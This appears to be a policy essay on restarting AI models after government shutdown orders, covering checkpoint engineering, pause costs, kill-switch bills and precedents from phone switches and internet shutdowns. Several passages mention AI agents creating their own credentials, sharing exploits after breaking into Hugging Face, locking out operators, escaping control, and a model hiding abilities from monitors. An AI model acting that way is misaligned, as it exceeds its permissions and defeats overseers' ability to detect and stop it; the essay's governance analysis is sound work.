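In June 2026 Anthropic waited eighteen days for the Commerce Department to lift its controls on Fable 5, then reopened the model to the public within about a day. The reopening was quick because Anthropic still had the weights and the systems that ran them. A shutdown is technically reversible if the developer still has what it needs to run the model or continue training it, and legally reversible if someone has the power to let the developer resume and a procedure for deciding when.

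### Returning a model to service

A machine that serves a model keeps almost nothing from one request to the next, so staff can restart it by loading the weights again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a restart time of under 60 seconds for one failed machine. Restarting a whole service takes longer, because the developer may have since given the machines to another model and has to reissue any passwords it revoked. Readmitting customers gradually would also be wise, because their software may send all its waiting requests at once.

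The preservation duty in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers only weights and telemetry, but a working service also depends on filters, connections to tools and customers' fine-tuned versions of the model. The company has its own reasons to keep these, but a hasty cleanup could delete a customer's fine-tuned version, and the customer may have no copy.

The way people stop a model affects how hard it is to restart. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, ranks responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring to disconnecting a data center from the electricity grid, which it calls the least precise and most costly step. A developer that closed its gateway can reopen it by changing a setting, but after a power cut, staff have to restart every machine in the building, including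 those of unrelated customers.

If an agent caused the emergency, the developer should also look for anything the agent left behind. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, an agent creates login credentials for itself, and nobody has a complete list of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had shared messages about vulnerabilities and successful exploits, as Lieu (2026) recounts in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*. A restarted agent that found such messages could continue the attack.

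### Resuming a training run

A training run is harder to restart because its machines hold work in progress. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training resumes, has to include the weights, the position in the training schedule and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a common optimizer uses six times as much memory as the weights. A company that kept only the weights could probably continue training, but less smoothly. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights does not clearly cover the other parts of a checkpoint.

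Developers have a lot of experience restarting training because large runs often fail. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's training on about 16,000 chips, which hardware failures interrupted every 2.78 hours on average. They also describe a run on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept stopping it to change the code. ByteDance nevertheless kept a job on 9,600 chips doing useful work 97 percent of the time for three months.

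Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, studied the training of a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. The table compares its figures with others, including those in *Leto* (2026), a study of fast recovery.

| Source | Chips | Time between checkpoints | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (advice) | 512 | 5 to 10 minutes | About 5 minutes with a replacement machine |
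| Lablup (measured) | 480 | 2 hours 14 minutes in the main phase | 33 minutes to reload, on average |
| Wan and colleagues (usual practice) | About 10,000 | 30 minutes or 100 training steps | Often more than 10 minutes |
| *Leto* (an existing method, measured) | 64 | Copies kept in memory | 88 seconds, including 53 to redo lost work |

The 88-second recovery would not be possible after a full shutdown. It relies on copies of the training state in the memory of running machines, and turning off all the machines erases those copies. The developer then has to load a checkpoint from storage and reconnect the chips. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that setting up communication between 2,048 chips can take 1,000 seconds.

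A restart can also fail. Lablup recorded 12 series of automatic restart attempts, and only a third ended in success. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5 percent of the time.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a sudden stop. A standard formula for the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of 2 × *s* × *f*, where *s* is the time needed to save a checkpoint and *f* is the average time between failures. In Lablup's main phase, *s* was about 18 seconds and *f* about 56 hours, so the formula gives 45 minutes, a third of the interval the operators used. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance can save at every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9 percent.

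After a shutdown, a developer may need a checkpoint saved before the problem began. The handbook recommends keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting the rest automatically. If the developer saves one every ten minutes, those three cover about half an hour of training. If investigators find that a dangerous behavior entered the model a week earlier, all three will contain it, and the developer may have to start over from a much earlier stage. Keeping more checkpoints takes a lot of storage. The cluster that Lablup studied used about 510 additional terabytes in 55 days, mostly for checkpoints.

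### What a pause costs

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips that each cost $3 an hour, and an order stops the run without warning. Suppose also that the developer loses 0.98 hours of work, the average for Lablup's operators, and needs the same 33 minutes to reload.

| Chip-hours lost | One-hour pause | Thirty-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last checkpoint | 98,000 | 98,000 |
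| Machines idle during the pause | 100,000 | 72,000,000 |
| Machines idle while reloading | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Total | 253,000 | 72,153,000 |
| Cost | $759,000 | $216 million |

On the 480 chips that did the training in Lablup's study, the same pauses would waste about 1,200 and 346,000 chip-hours.

If the shutdown order gives the developer 30 seconds to save a checkpoint first, the one-hour pause costs almost 40 percent less, and the thirty-day pause about 0.14 percent less. Reloading might take much longer on this many chips than it did on 480, but even a full day of it would add only about 3 percent to the cost of the thirty-day pause.

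Almost all the cost of a long pause comes from idle machines, and the developer can avoid much of it by using them for something else. If the developer moved 90 percent of the chips to other useful work after the first day, the thirty-day pause would cost about $29 million. This is possible when an order stops one training run, but not when it closes the data center.

These figures exclude the cost of finishing the model a month late, which could be larger if a competitor releases a similar model first. But for a large developer, an hour's pause in training is much like an ordinary equipment failure. Cost is therefore a weak reason to refuse a brief precautionary stop, but the potential cost of a long delay is a good reason to insist on a procedure for restarting.

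### Who decides that a model may return

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security or a court decides whether to allow a restart, but the Act sets no conditions for one. The company must preserve evidence that might justify a restart, but nobody has to examine it for that purpose. The department's audit only has to verify that the company obeyed the shutdown order.

The appeal deadlines make this worse. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, which may be enough time to argue that the order was a mistake but is seldom enough to repair a model. Anthropic announced its new classifier on the eighteenth day, more than two weeks after the bill's deadline to petition would have passed.

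The 60-day limit for challenging the order in the D.C. Circuit also runs from the original order. The bill provides no procedure for a company that fixes its model in the third month. The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and might be able to sue under general administrative law if the Secretary refused. In either kind of case, the company would normally have to show that the Secretary had acted unlawfully or without a reasonable basis, and the Secretary would not have to prove that the model was still dangerous.

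New clause 12, which Sobel (2026) titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, handles restarts better. Regulations made under it would have to require incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data center could resume operations.

But the clause does not specify who would judge whether the measures were good enough, or how soon. It also puts the duty on the data center operator, who may know nothing about the model. The developer might have to make the actual repair, while the operator could most easily prevent a recurrence by refusing to host the model again. The review applies when "a data centre" resumes, so the clause might not require one if the Secretary of State had stopped only one AI system and left the building open.

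The evidence a developer can offer depends on what went wrong. For a jailbreak, the developer can repeat the attack against the repaired model and count how often it still works. If an agent pursued a goal that nobody intended, the developer has to find the cause and test the model in similar situations. The hardest case is a model that hid an ability from its monitors, since it might also hide that ability from the tests. In all three cases the developer has to run the model to test it, so an order that stops all inference should make an exception for isolated testing.

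When the evidence is inconclusive, whether a model can be restarted depends on who bears the burden of proof. A model that once concealed something may never be restarted if the developer must prove that it is safe, but if the government must prove that it is still dangerous, the model may be restarted because nobody can explain what happened. A sensible rule might put the burden on the government at first and move it to the developer once the government has shown that the model caused serious harm or evaded its controls.

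### What a restart cannot restore

Restarting a model does not undo harm that occurred while it was off. If a hospital's scheduling agent stops, staff can rebook an operation, but the patient's condition may have worsened by then. Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand continuously, so if they lose a forecasting model and misjudge demand, a blackout could occur before the model is restored.

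Cyber defense has a similar problem. An intruder who breaks in while a defensive model is offline may copy data and create new accounts. The restarted model may help find the intruder, but it cannot retrieve the copied data.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike reached the most sensitive parts of Windows and caused an immediate global outage. The outage gave some idea of the possible scale of disruption. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, report that it disrupted major airlines, hospitals and banks and led to the cancellation of nearly 7,000 flights. Kramer and Fu (2024), in *Promoting the Resilience of Health Care Information Systems*, describe health care workers waking to emails that declared systemwide emergencies.

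Losing an AI model would usually do less damage than this, because the customer's own computers would still work. A doctor who uses a chatbot to summarize notes can read the notes instead. The damage would be more similar where AI agents do the work themselves and the people who used to do it have left or forgotten how.

### Could a shutdown cause a disaster?

Some critics argue that a mandatory shutdown switch could itself endanger critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's opinion article predicts that AI agents will become embedded in banking, power grids and water systems, and objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would build a point of failure into all of them. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. It argues that a switch would not solve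 this problem and would put critical infrastructure at new risk. It favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

A forced shutdown can cut off all of a model's customers at once, as critics rightly point out. Many of them would then turn to the same few alternatives, which might not have enough computing power to serve them. A utility that had arranged a backup with a rival developer could find that thousands of other companies had made the same arrangement.

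A utility that cannot operate without one company's model already has a single point of failure. The developer could suffer an outage, go bankrupt or choose to withdraw the model. A shutdown law adds another way to lose the service, but the utility needs a backup even without such a law. The resilience that critics recommend would also make a shutdown safer.

Lieu answers that the response is "graduated by design" and that a shutdown is the last resort. But the Secretary only has to consider requiring that dependent operations be moved to a backup system.

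An earlier version of the model is the easiest backup if it does not have the same fault. For functions whose failure could kill people, customers also need a backup that does not depend on the developer, such as simpler software or trained people. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organizations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt operations around the world. A hospital that has never practiced its plan may find that its paper forms are out of date.

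The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice only after a shutdown order, so a hospital might not be notified until the model has stopped. Even thirty minutes' warning would let staff finish urgent tasks and switch to other systems. But when an agent is attacking a network, thirty minutes may be too long to wait, and the warning could also reach the attacker. A law could require advance notice by default and let the official shorten it for stated reasons.

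Officials can weigh the disruption properly only if they know who depends on the model. A developer could keep a confidential list of critical customers, the longest interruption each can tolerate and the backup each has tested. An official might learn from it that a hospital can manage for four hours and a water company for two days, and could order a pause within those limits. The list would go out of date quickly, because customers keep building the model into new products.

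These preparations make a shutdown much less likely to cause a disaster, but it would still do some harm. Some shutdowns will be worth that harm. For example, if a model is helping attackers open dams, disconnecting a few hospitals that use it may be less harmful than leaving it running.

### Expiry dates and renewal

If a shutdown order has no expiry date, the model stays off until someone acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, provisional orders last at most 45 days and final orders at most 90, after which the model comes back unless an official makes a new decision.

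A 45-day limit on the order would have made no difference in June 2026, because Fable 5 was back after 19 days. If the law had instead ended the order after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, the Commerce Department would have had to show its evidence about the jailbreak by June 26, four days before it lifted the controls. Anthropic could have answered with its tests of other models, and a judge would have compared the two accounts.

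Renewal by the official who issued the order is a weaker check. The US Energy Department has used a series of temporary emergency orders to keep J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, open past its planned retirement. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit vacated one of these orders, saying the department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent interventions that the statute did not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

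In November, the department issued its seventh order for the plant. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the plant's owner said it had spent more than $300 million on keeping the plant open. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the extension late on a Friday, according to AP's *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026).

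These orders kept something running rather than shut down, but they raise the same procedural problem as a shutdown order. Although each order was temporary, together they had most of the effect of a permanent one. The court that eventually intervened would also review orders under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Making orders under that bill expire would not be enough, because an order requires only that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary could cite the same incident again each time an order lapsed. A useful expiry clause would require new evidence that the danger persists, and preferably a judge's approval.

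A shutdown order can expire while the model is still dangerous. The developer might do the minimum and wait for the order to lapse. A judge might also refuse to renew it because the evidence is classified or too technical, and the unrepaired model would return to service. Court delays would prolong the shutdown if the law keeps the order in force until the judge rules, and end it otherwise. One compromise is to allow a single short extension while the judge considers the case.

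The decision to restart a model may depend heavily on evidence about the danger. Suppose a shutdown costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, and the feared incident would cause $1 billion in damage. Keeping the model off is worthwhile as long as the daily chance of the incident is above 1 percent. If the damage would be $100 million, the chance has to be above 10 percent. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, and the example ignores deaths that the incident or the shutdown might cause. But officials who had to renew an order would at least have to explain why they thought the danger was still large enough to justify it.

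### Tested restart plans

A restart plan would name the person who approves the restart, the tests the model must pass and the signs that would make the developer shut it down again. It would also set the order in which customers regain access. If the danger came from unknown users, known organizations should return first, as they did with Mythos 5. If the model itself misbehaved, starting with people who use it for unimportant tasks would be safer, with hospitals staying on their backups for longer.

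Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Britain's new clause 12 requires anyone to rehearse restarting a model. The exercises in the British clause cover only the shutdown. Rehearsing the restart too could uncover a missing password or a checkpoint that will not load.

Readmitting users gradually limits the damage if the repair has failed, but it reveals only faults that are fairly common. Suppose the developer first readmits 1 percent of its users, who send 10 million requests a day. A fault that occurs once in a million requests would appear about ten times on the first day, while one that occurs once in a billion would take about 100 days to appear, on average. The developer would therefore need to find the cause of a rare but catastrophic fault before readmitting anyone.

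Testing restart plans takes engineers' time and spare machines, which the developer pays for even if no emergency ever comes. But a tested plan would give an official deciding whether to lift a shutdown order an option between keeping the model off and returning it to everyone. The official could approve the first stage for a week, look at the results and stop there if the fault came back.

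## Whether a ready switch gets used more

Rehearsed shutdowns, backups and restart plans all make stopping a model less disruptive, so officials will probably do it more readily. People disagree about whether officials will choose small, well-targeted measures that this preparation makes possible, or order large ones for weaker reasons.

### The two arguments

Supporters of a ready shutdown mechanism argue that officials will intervene in a serious emergency whether or not anyone has prepared for it. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". According to the release, officials could fit their response to the incident. Alex Sobel made a similar case in Britain, calling the gap between the threats and the country's preparedness "untenable" in remarks that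 ControlAI quotes.

Their best example of improvisation is the June 2026 order against Anthropic. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, opposed the order and explains well why export controls were such a poor fit. These controls work on goods that inspectors can count and visit, because the goods have serial numbers and storage facilities, and a model in the cloud has neither.

But R Street concludes from the episode that once officials have used an order in this way, it becomes "a standing policy tool" for any later administration, which could turn it on any company that had become inconvenient, without showing actual harm. R Street was writing about export law, but the argument is stronger for a shutdown mechanism that developers must keep ready. The opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the government too much discretion over what counts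 as a risk. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline of shutdowns "on a whim".

Both predictions could come true, because officials could intervene more often overall while ordering fewer broad shutdowns. Simple algebra shows when that would happen.

### A simple model

Suppose an official learns of an incident that will do harm *s* if nobody intervenes. A broad measure, such as shutting the model down, prevents all the harm and costs *B*. A narrow one, such as disabling a single ability, prevents a share *r* of the harm and costs *N*. Harm and cost are in the same units, say millions of dollars, and the official wants to minimize the sum of the remaining harm and the cost of the measure.

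- If only the broad measure exists, the official uses it when *s* is greater than *B*.
- If both exist, the narrow measure is better than nothing when *rs* is greater than *N*, which means when *s* is greater than *N*/*r*.
- The broad measure is better than the narrow one when *s* − *B* is greater than *rs* − *N*, which means when *s* is greater than (*B* − *N*)/(1 − *r*).

The last threshold can be high because, once the narrow measure has removed most of the harm, a full shutdown removes only the remaining (1 − *r*)*s* and costs an extra *B* − *N*.

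Let *B* be 10, *N* be 2 and *r* be 0.8. Without the narrow measure, the official shuts the model down when the harm exceeds 10. With it, the official uses the narrow measure when the harm exceeds 2.5 and shuts the model down only when the harm exceeds 40. If the law also cuts the cost of a shutdown, *B*, to 4, the official again shuts the model down when the harm exceeds 10.

| Harm | Broad measure only, costing 10 | Both measures, broad costing 10 | Both measures, broad costing 4 | Broad measure only, costing 4 |
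|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | Nothing | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| 20 | Broad | Narrow | Broad | Broad |
| 50 | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad |

How often officials act depends on how many incidents of each size occur. Suppose there are 100 incidents with harm between 2.5 and 10, ten between 10 and 40, and one above 40. An official who has only the broad measure, a shutdown at a cost of 10, orders 11 shutdowns. Adding the narrow measure raises the number of interventions to 111, but only one of them is a shutdown. If the cost of a shutdown then falls to 4, the official again orders 11 shutdowns and uses the narrow measure 100 times.

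A law that requires developers to prepare only for full shutdown, as SB 1047 did, corresponds to the last column of the table. It makes full shutdown easier without adding an alternative. A law that also requires graduated measures could reduce the number of shutdowns, as long as it does not make shutdown too easy compared with those measures.

The threshold for shutting the model down depends heavily on how much harm the narrow measure removes. If it removed half the harm instead of 80 percent, the official's threshold would be 16, and if it removed 95 percent, the threshold would be 160. Disabling one ability might remove nearly all the harm from a jailbreak, but it would remove much less from an agent that had already escaped and could find another route.

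More frequent action is justified in this model. When the harm is 5, the official spends 2 on the narrow measure to prevent 4. When the harm is 20 and a shutdown costs only 4, shutting down the AI is better than the narrow measure, which costs 2 and leaves a harm of 4.

This holds only if *B* includes the burden a shutdown places on everyone. A law can lower the burden in two ways. Backups and tested restart plans reduce the disruption to customers, so the actual burden falls. Letting an official act without a judge makes an order easier to give but doesn't reduce the disruption. Suppose a shutdown still places a burden of 10 on the public, but the official feels only 4 of it. At a harm of 20, the official orders a shutdown, although the narrow measure would have left the public better off by 4.

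### Mistakes and bad motives

A narrow measure can keep an official who overestimates a model's harm from shutting it down unnecessarily. Suppose the true harm is 5 but the official believes it is 25. If a shutdown is the only option and would cause a loss of 10, the official shuts down a model that should have stayed on. If the narrow measure is also available, the official chooses it, which happens to be right. But if a shutdown would cause a loss of only 4, the same mistake leads to a shutdown even when the narrow measure is available.

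It offers much less protection from an official who wants to hurt the company. Suppose a shutdown brings the official a private benefit of 8, perhaps by punishing a political opponent, and the narrow measure brings none. Even if a shutdown costs 10, the official prefers it whenever the harm exceeds 2, and never uses the narrow measure. If the private benefit exceeds 10, the official will shut down even a harmless model. If the cost of a shutdown falls to 4, any private benefit above 4 is enough.

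Narrow measures can also be abused in ways that broad ones are not. An official who wants to silence one critic might suspend the critic's account, even when closing the whole service would do the official more harm than good.

The model cannot predict how common such officials are. Cases from other fields differ from AI in important ways, but they involve real governments able to turn something off.

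### California's smartphone switch

In 2011 managers of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's subway system, cut off mobile phone service in four stations before planned protests against the police, according to Common Dreams (2014). California responded with a law limiting when officials could interrupt communications. In 2014 it passed another, State Senator Mark Leno's SB 962, which required a switch in the phones themselves.

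California's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017) applies to smartphones made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state. Each phone must come with a feature that can make its main functions unusable to a thief, even after a factory reset. The owner can reverse the lock after recovering the phone and can turn the feature off at any time. A locked phone can still call 911. A retailer who knowingly sells a phone without the feature can face a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

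The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had opposed the bill. In a letter to the Assembly, EFF (2014) accepted that anti-theft tools were useful but pointed out that phone owners already had dozens of them. Its more serious objection was that criminals or the police could exploit a switch built into every phone. The earlier statute had set out a legal process for cutting people off, and EFF argued on its website that the new bill would remove "a large barrier" to abuse by supplying the technical means. It expected the owner's right to opt out to make little difference, because people rarely change default settings.

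The switch seems to have reduced theft, but most of the early evidence comes from before the law took effect. SFBay, a local news site, reported that smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell 27 percent, from 2,368 in 2013 to 1,728 in 2014. Apple had introduced its switch in September 2013, according to AP's *Drop in smartphone thefts after introduction of kill switch*. Robberies of iPhones fell from 1,559 to 936. Subtracting these from the totals shows that robberies of other phones fell only 2 percent, from 809 to 792. Better policing should have reduced both kinds of robbery, so the difference is fairly good evidence that Apple's switch worked.

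The added effect of the legal duty is harder to measure. Hollyfield (2017), in *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law*, reports a further fall of 22 percent from 2015 to 2016, which officials credited to the law. Robberies were then about half their 2013 level. But ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco, but not on BART* (2017) found no similar improvement on the trains. These later figures also do not separate phones with the switch from those without it.

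EFF's fear does not appear to have come true, since there is no well-known case of California officials using the phones' switch against a protest. One reason may be that officials could cut people off more easily by turning off the network, as BART had already done to passengers in its stations, than by locking thousands of individual phones.

The other reason may be the legal limits on official use of the switch, which SB 962 made subject to the earlier statute. That statute, as recorded in the California Code, required a court order before the interruption. The judge had to find both probable cause to believe that someone was using or would use the service unlawfully and a serious and immediate danger to the public. The order had to interfere with no more communication than necessary and end when the danger did.

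In an extreme emergency, with people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, an agency could act before applying for an order. It then had six hours to apply, or 24 if it gave sworn reasons for the delay. It normally also had to post a notice on its website. Common Dreams objected that police could declare such an emergency themselves and label a protest as one. A protest can easily end within six hours, so a judge might not see the case until after the cutoff had disrupted the protest. Still, the police would have known that they would have to justify the cutoff.

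There is limited reason to expect the same restraint with AI. Each phone owner controls a switch for only one phone and has no reason to misuse it, whereas an AI developer's switch can stop a service for millions of people who have no say. The phone law also gave officials no new power to order phones locked, which makes it a better precedent for SB 1047 than for the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Russia's filtering equipment

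In April 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to stop people from using the messaging app Telegram by blocking the internet addresses it relied on. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon's and Google's clouds. This disrupted many unrelated services, but Telegram mostly kept working. A law that took effect in November 2019 then required internet providers to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor itself could operate centrally.

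The new equipment made more selective action possible. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used it to slow Twitter down without blocking it. The filter matched any site name containing t.co, Twitter's short address, so at first it also slowed sites such as microsoft.com. Even with that mistake, the action was narrower than the attempt to block Telegram.

But Russia used the equipment for more than replacing clumsier measures. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after invading Ukraine in 2022, and YouTube became very slow for Russian users in 2024. From 2025 the authorities also repeatedly cut off mobile internet in whole regions, often citing Ukrainian drones. Phone companies can do this without filtering equipment, so the equipment did not cause these shutdowns, but having a more precise tool did not prevent them either.

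These events are consistent with the concern that a tool will be used more if it is easier to use. However, Russia was at war and becoming more repressive, so it would probably have censored more with any equipment. The Russian case applies most clearly to proposals that would let a government stop a model remotely. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the company would operate the switch, so it would at least know about every order.

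### Internet shutdowns at African elections

Elections in sub-Saharan Africa allow a better comparison, because some governments owned an internet provider and others had to persuade private companies. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) examined 33 national elections from 2014 to 2016, ten of which had an internet shutdown. They counted any serious disruption as a shutdown, including blocking major social media platforms and deliberately slowing the internet. They counted a government as an owner if it held at least 51 percent of one provider, even a small one.

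The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that always accompany an outcome. The three conditions were state ownership, autocratic government and election violence by people outside the government. The elections fall into four groups.

| Conditions | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned provider, autocracy | 6 | 6 |
| State-owned provider, democracy | 14 | 0 |
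| No state-owned provider, election violence | 4 | 4 |
| No state-owned provider, no election violence | 9 | 0 |

Ownership alone made no difference. The rows add up to shutdowns in 6 of the 20 elections where the state owned a provider (30 percent) and 4 of the 13 where it did not (31 percent). Democracies that owned a provider did not shut down the internet in any of these elections, even the violent ones. Freyburg and Garbe also found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to own a provider, so the pattern does not simply reflect autocrats buying providers beforehand.

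Among autocracies, though, owning an internet provider may have lowered the threshold for a shutdown. Autocracies that owned one shut down the internet during both peaceful and violent elections, while those that didn't did so only during violent ones. The model predicts this pattern when shutdowns become easier. The evidence is thin, because few autocracies without a provider held a peaceful election. One was the Central African Republic in 2015, where the internet stayed on.

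A perfect fit with three conditions and 33 cases is also less impressive than it looks, because the results depend on a few judgments about how to classify countries. Freyburg and Garbe were unsure whether the blocking in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea was related to the elections, because both governments censor the internet constantly. They classified Gabon as a democracy, although other indexes rate it an autocracy. Reclassifying Gabon did not change the main result.

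Private ownership gave only modest protection. The Republic of Congo had only three providers, all private, and all three obeyed the government. Two belonged to large Indian and South African companies, and the third to a Congolese investor from a family said to be close to the ruling elite. In Uganda, all the major providers cut off social media on polling day in 2016, but Vodafone Uganda, owned mainly by British and Dutch companies, kept its connection working. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that a company's willingness to comply may depend on where its shareholders are based. Many providers also accept license terms that may require them to suspend service at the government's request.

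International disapproval did not stop the shutdowns either. In May 2015 the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression and experts from other organizations declared internet kill switches impermissible under human rights law, even during conflicts. Six of the ten shutdowns in the study took place the following year. Creamer Media (2026) reports that African governments are imposing shutdowns more often, including five politically motivated ones in Senegal in three years.

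These findings on internet shutdowns partly apply to AI. The number of frontier developers is closer to Congo's three providers than to Uganda's eight, so a government can reach all of them quickly. Most are private and could refuse an order, but they depend on the government for contracts, licenses and goodwill. The motives differ, however. A government that turns off the internet during an election usually wants to stop people from communicating, whereas the harm from an AI model may be a good reason to stop it. Still, the fourteen democracies are the best evidence here that being able to order a shutdown does not by itself lead a government to do so.

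### Emergency powers in constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency and take on extra powers. Economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether governments declare emergencies more often when the rules make it easy. They define ease mainly by who can declare an emergency, who must consent and what events justify one.

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) covers 1985 to 2014, when at least 137 countries declared an emergency. Where declaring one was easier, governments did so more often after natural disasters but not after political turmoil, possibly because a government struggling to stay in office has so much to gain from extra powers that a procedural hurdle hardly affects its decision. In the model, such a government corresponds to an official with a large private benefit.

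They also found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This helps the case for preparing a legal procedure, since governments evidently act even without one. However, this was a simple comparison, and the two groups of countries may differ in other ways.

Governments often break their own rules on emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations (13%) as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept them beyond the maximum term. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, governments that needed a second legislative chamber to approve the declaration also broke them more often than those that didn't. Some may have bypassed the second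 chamber because its approval was too hard to get, or a longer procedure may offer more rules to break.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk of governments acting unlawfully during the pandemic. Democracies were also substantially more likely to declare unlawful emergencies during the pandemic than before it. This counts against the hope that officials with a broad, convenient power will have no reason to exceed it.

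Some governments avoided declaring an emergency at all. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many of them used executive decrees instead during the first wave of the pandemic. Similarly, if Congress created an AI shutdown power with strict conditions, American officials might keep using export controls because those have fewer conditions. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure is meant to prevent this.

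Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdogan used a state of emergency to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that countries take longer to return to normal where declaring an emergency can give the executive more power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. But countries usually declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, which may itself weaken democracy.

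The size of these effects is a poor guide to AI, because emergency rule affects a whole country's rights and courts, while an AI shutdown order affects one company and its customers. The finding about procedural hurdles is more useful, because the AI Kill Switch Act would set few such hurdles. Lower hurdles should lead to more orders if AI incidents resemble natural disasters, where the danger is obvious and responding brings little political advantage, but if they resemble political turmoil, officials may be just as willing to intervene with the hurdles in place.

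### Safeguards that an AI law could borrow

California's old statute on interrupting communications applied to companies as well as officials. A phone company could not cut off service at the government's request to protect public safety unless the government had a court order or had followed the emergency procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act does not ban developers from complying with informal requests. Adding such a ban would give them a lawful reason to refuse, which Uganda's providers apparently lacked. California also protected companies from lawsuits if they relied in good faith on a judge's order or on an agency's signed statement that it would seek one. A company with that protection risks little by obeying, so the ban on complying with informal requests matters more.

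The statute expired on January 1, 2020, but the state's Penal Code now has similar rules, and broader cutoffs require more demanding procedures. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a supervising police official can have service cut off for a single hostage-taker without first asking a judge. Cutting off a service more generally usually takes a court order. California Code's *Penal Code section 11473* also requires, as the older statute did not, that people still have "ample alternative means of communication". If an order would cut off every customer in an area, California Code's *Penal Code § 11476* sends it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out.

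An AI law could follow the same pattern by letting an official suspend accounts involved in an incident at once, but requiring a judge's approval to stop a whole model and a second department's agreement to stop all of a developer's models. The judge could consider whether customers had another model they could use. In the earlier example, engineering reduced the cost of a shutdown from 10 to 4, and broad action started at a harm of 10. If the procedure added 6 to the cost the official felt, broad action would again start at a harm of 40, while narrow action would still start at 2.5. The engineering would still make a necessary shutdown less disruptive for the public.

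Involving a judge or a second department may delay an urgently needed shutdown. California lets officials act first in an extreme emergency, but its *Penal Code Section 11475* (2023) keeps the six-hour target and the 24-hour limit for applying to a court. For an AI shutdown, an agency could probably write a short statement of the danger in that time, even if a full technical analysis took weeks. The law would also have to end the shutdown automatically if the agency missed the deadline, since otherwise an official could gain several days by filing late.

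The unlawful emergencies in the study by Bjørnskov and colleagues suggest that requiring approvals is not enough. An official who finds the procedure too slow may look for another statute or privately pressure the company. To prevent that, the law would have to prohibit officials from ordering shutdowns under other statutes or pressing for them privately, and let the developer and its customers sue if they did.

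## Attackers, insiders and foreign governments

Court orders and second approvals restrain officials who follow the law. They don't stop an intruder who sends a false shutdown command, and they do little to stop an employee with access to the real controls. A foreign government may be obeying its own law when it cuts off users in another country.

A shutdown law could worsen these dangers, which already exist because a developer that hosts its own model can turn it off. Today, an intruder who wanted to take a popular model offline everywhere might have to attack the developer's gateway and several clouds separately. A good shutdown mechanism would reach all of them with one command.

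An intruder might shut down a model that defends a bank's network just before breaking into the bank, or bet against a developer's shares and then take its model offline. An intruder might also block a genuine shutdown order so that a dangerous model keeps running. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act treats interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction as a covered incident, but probably doesn't cover sending a forged one.

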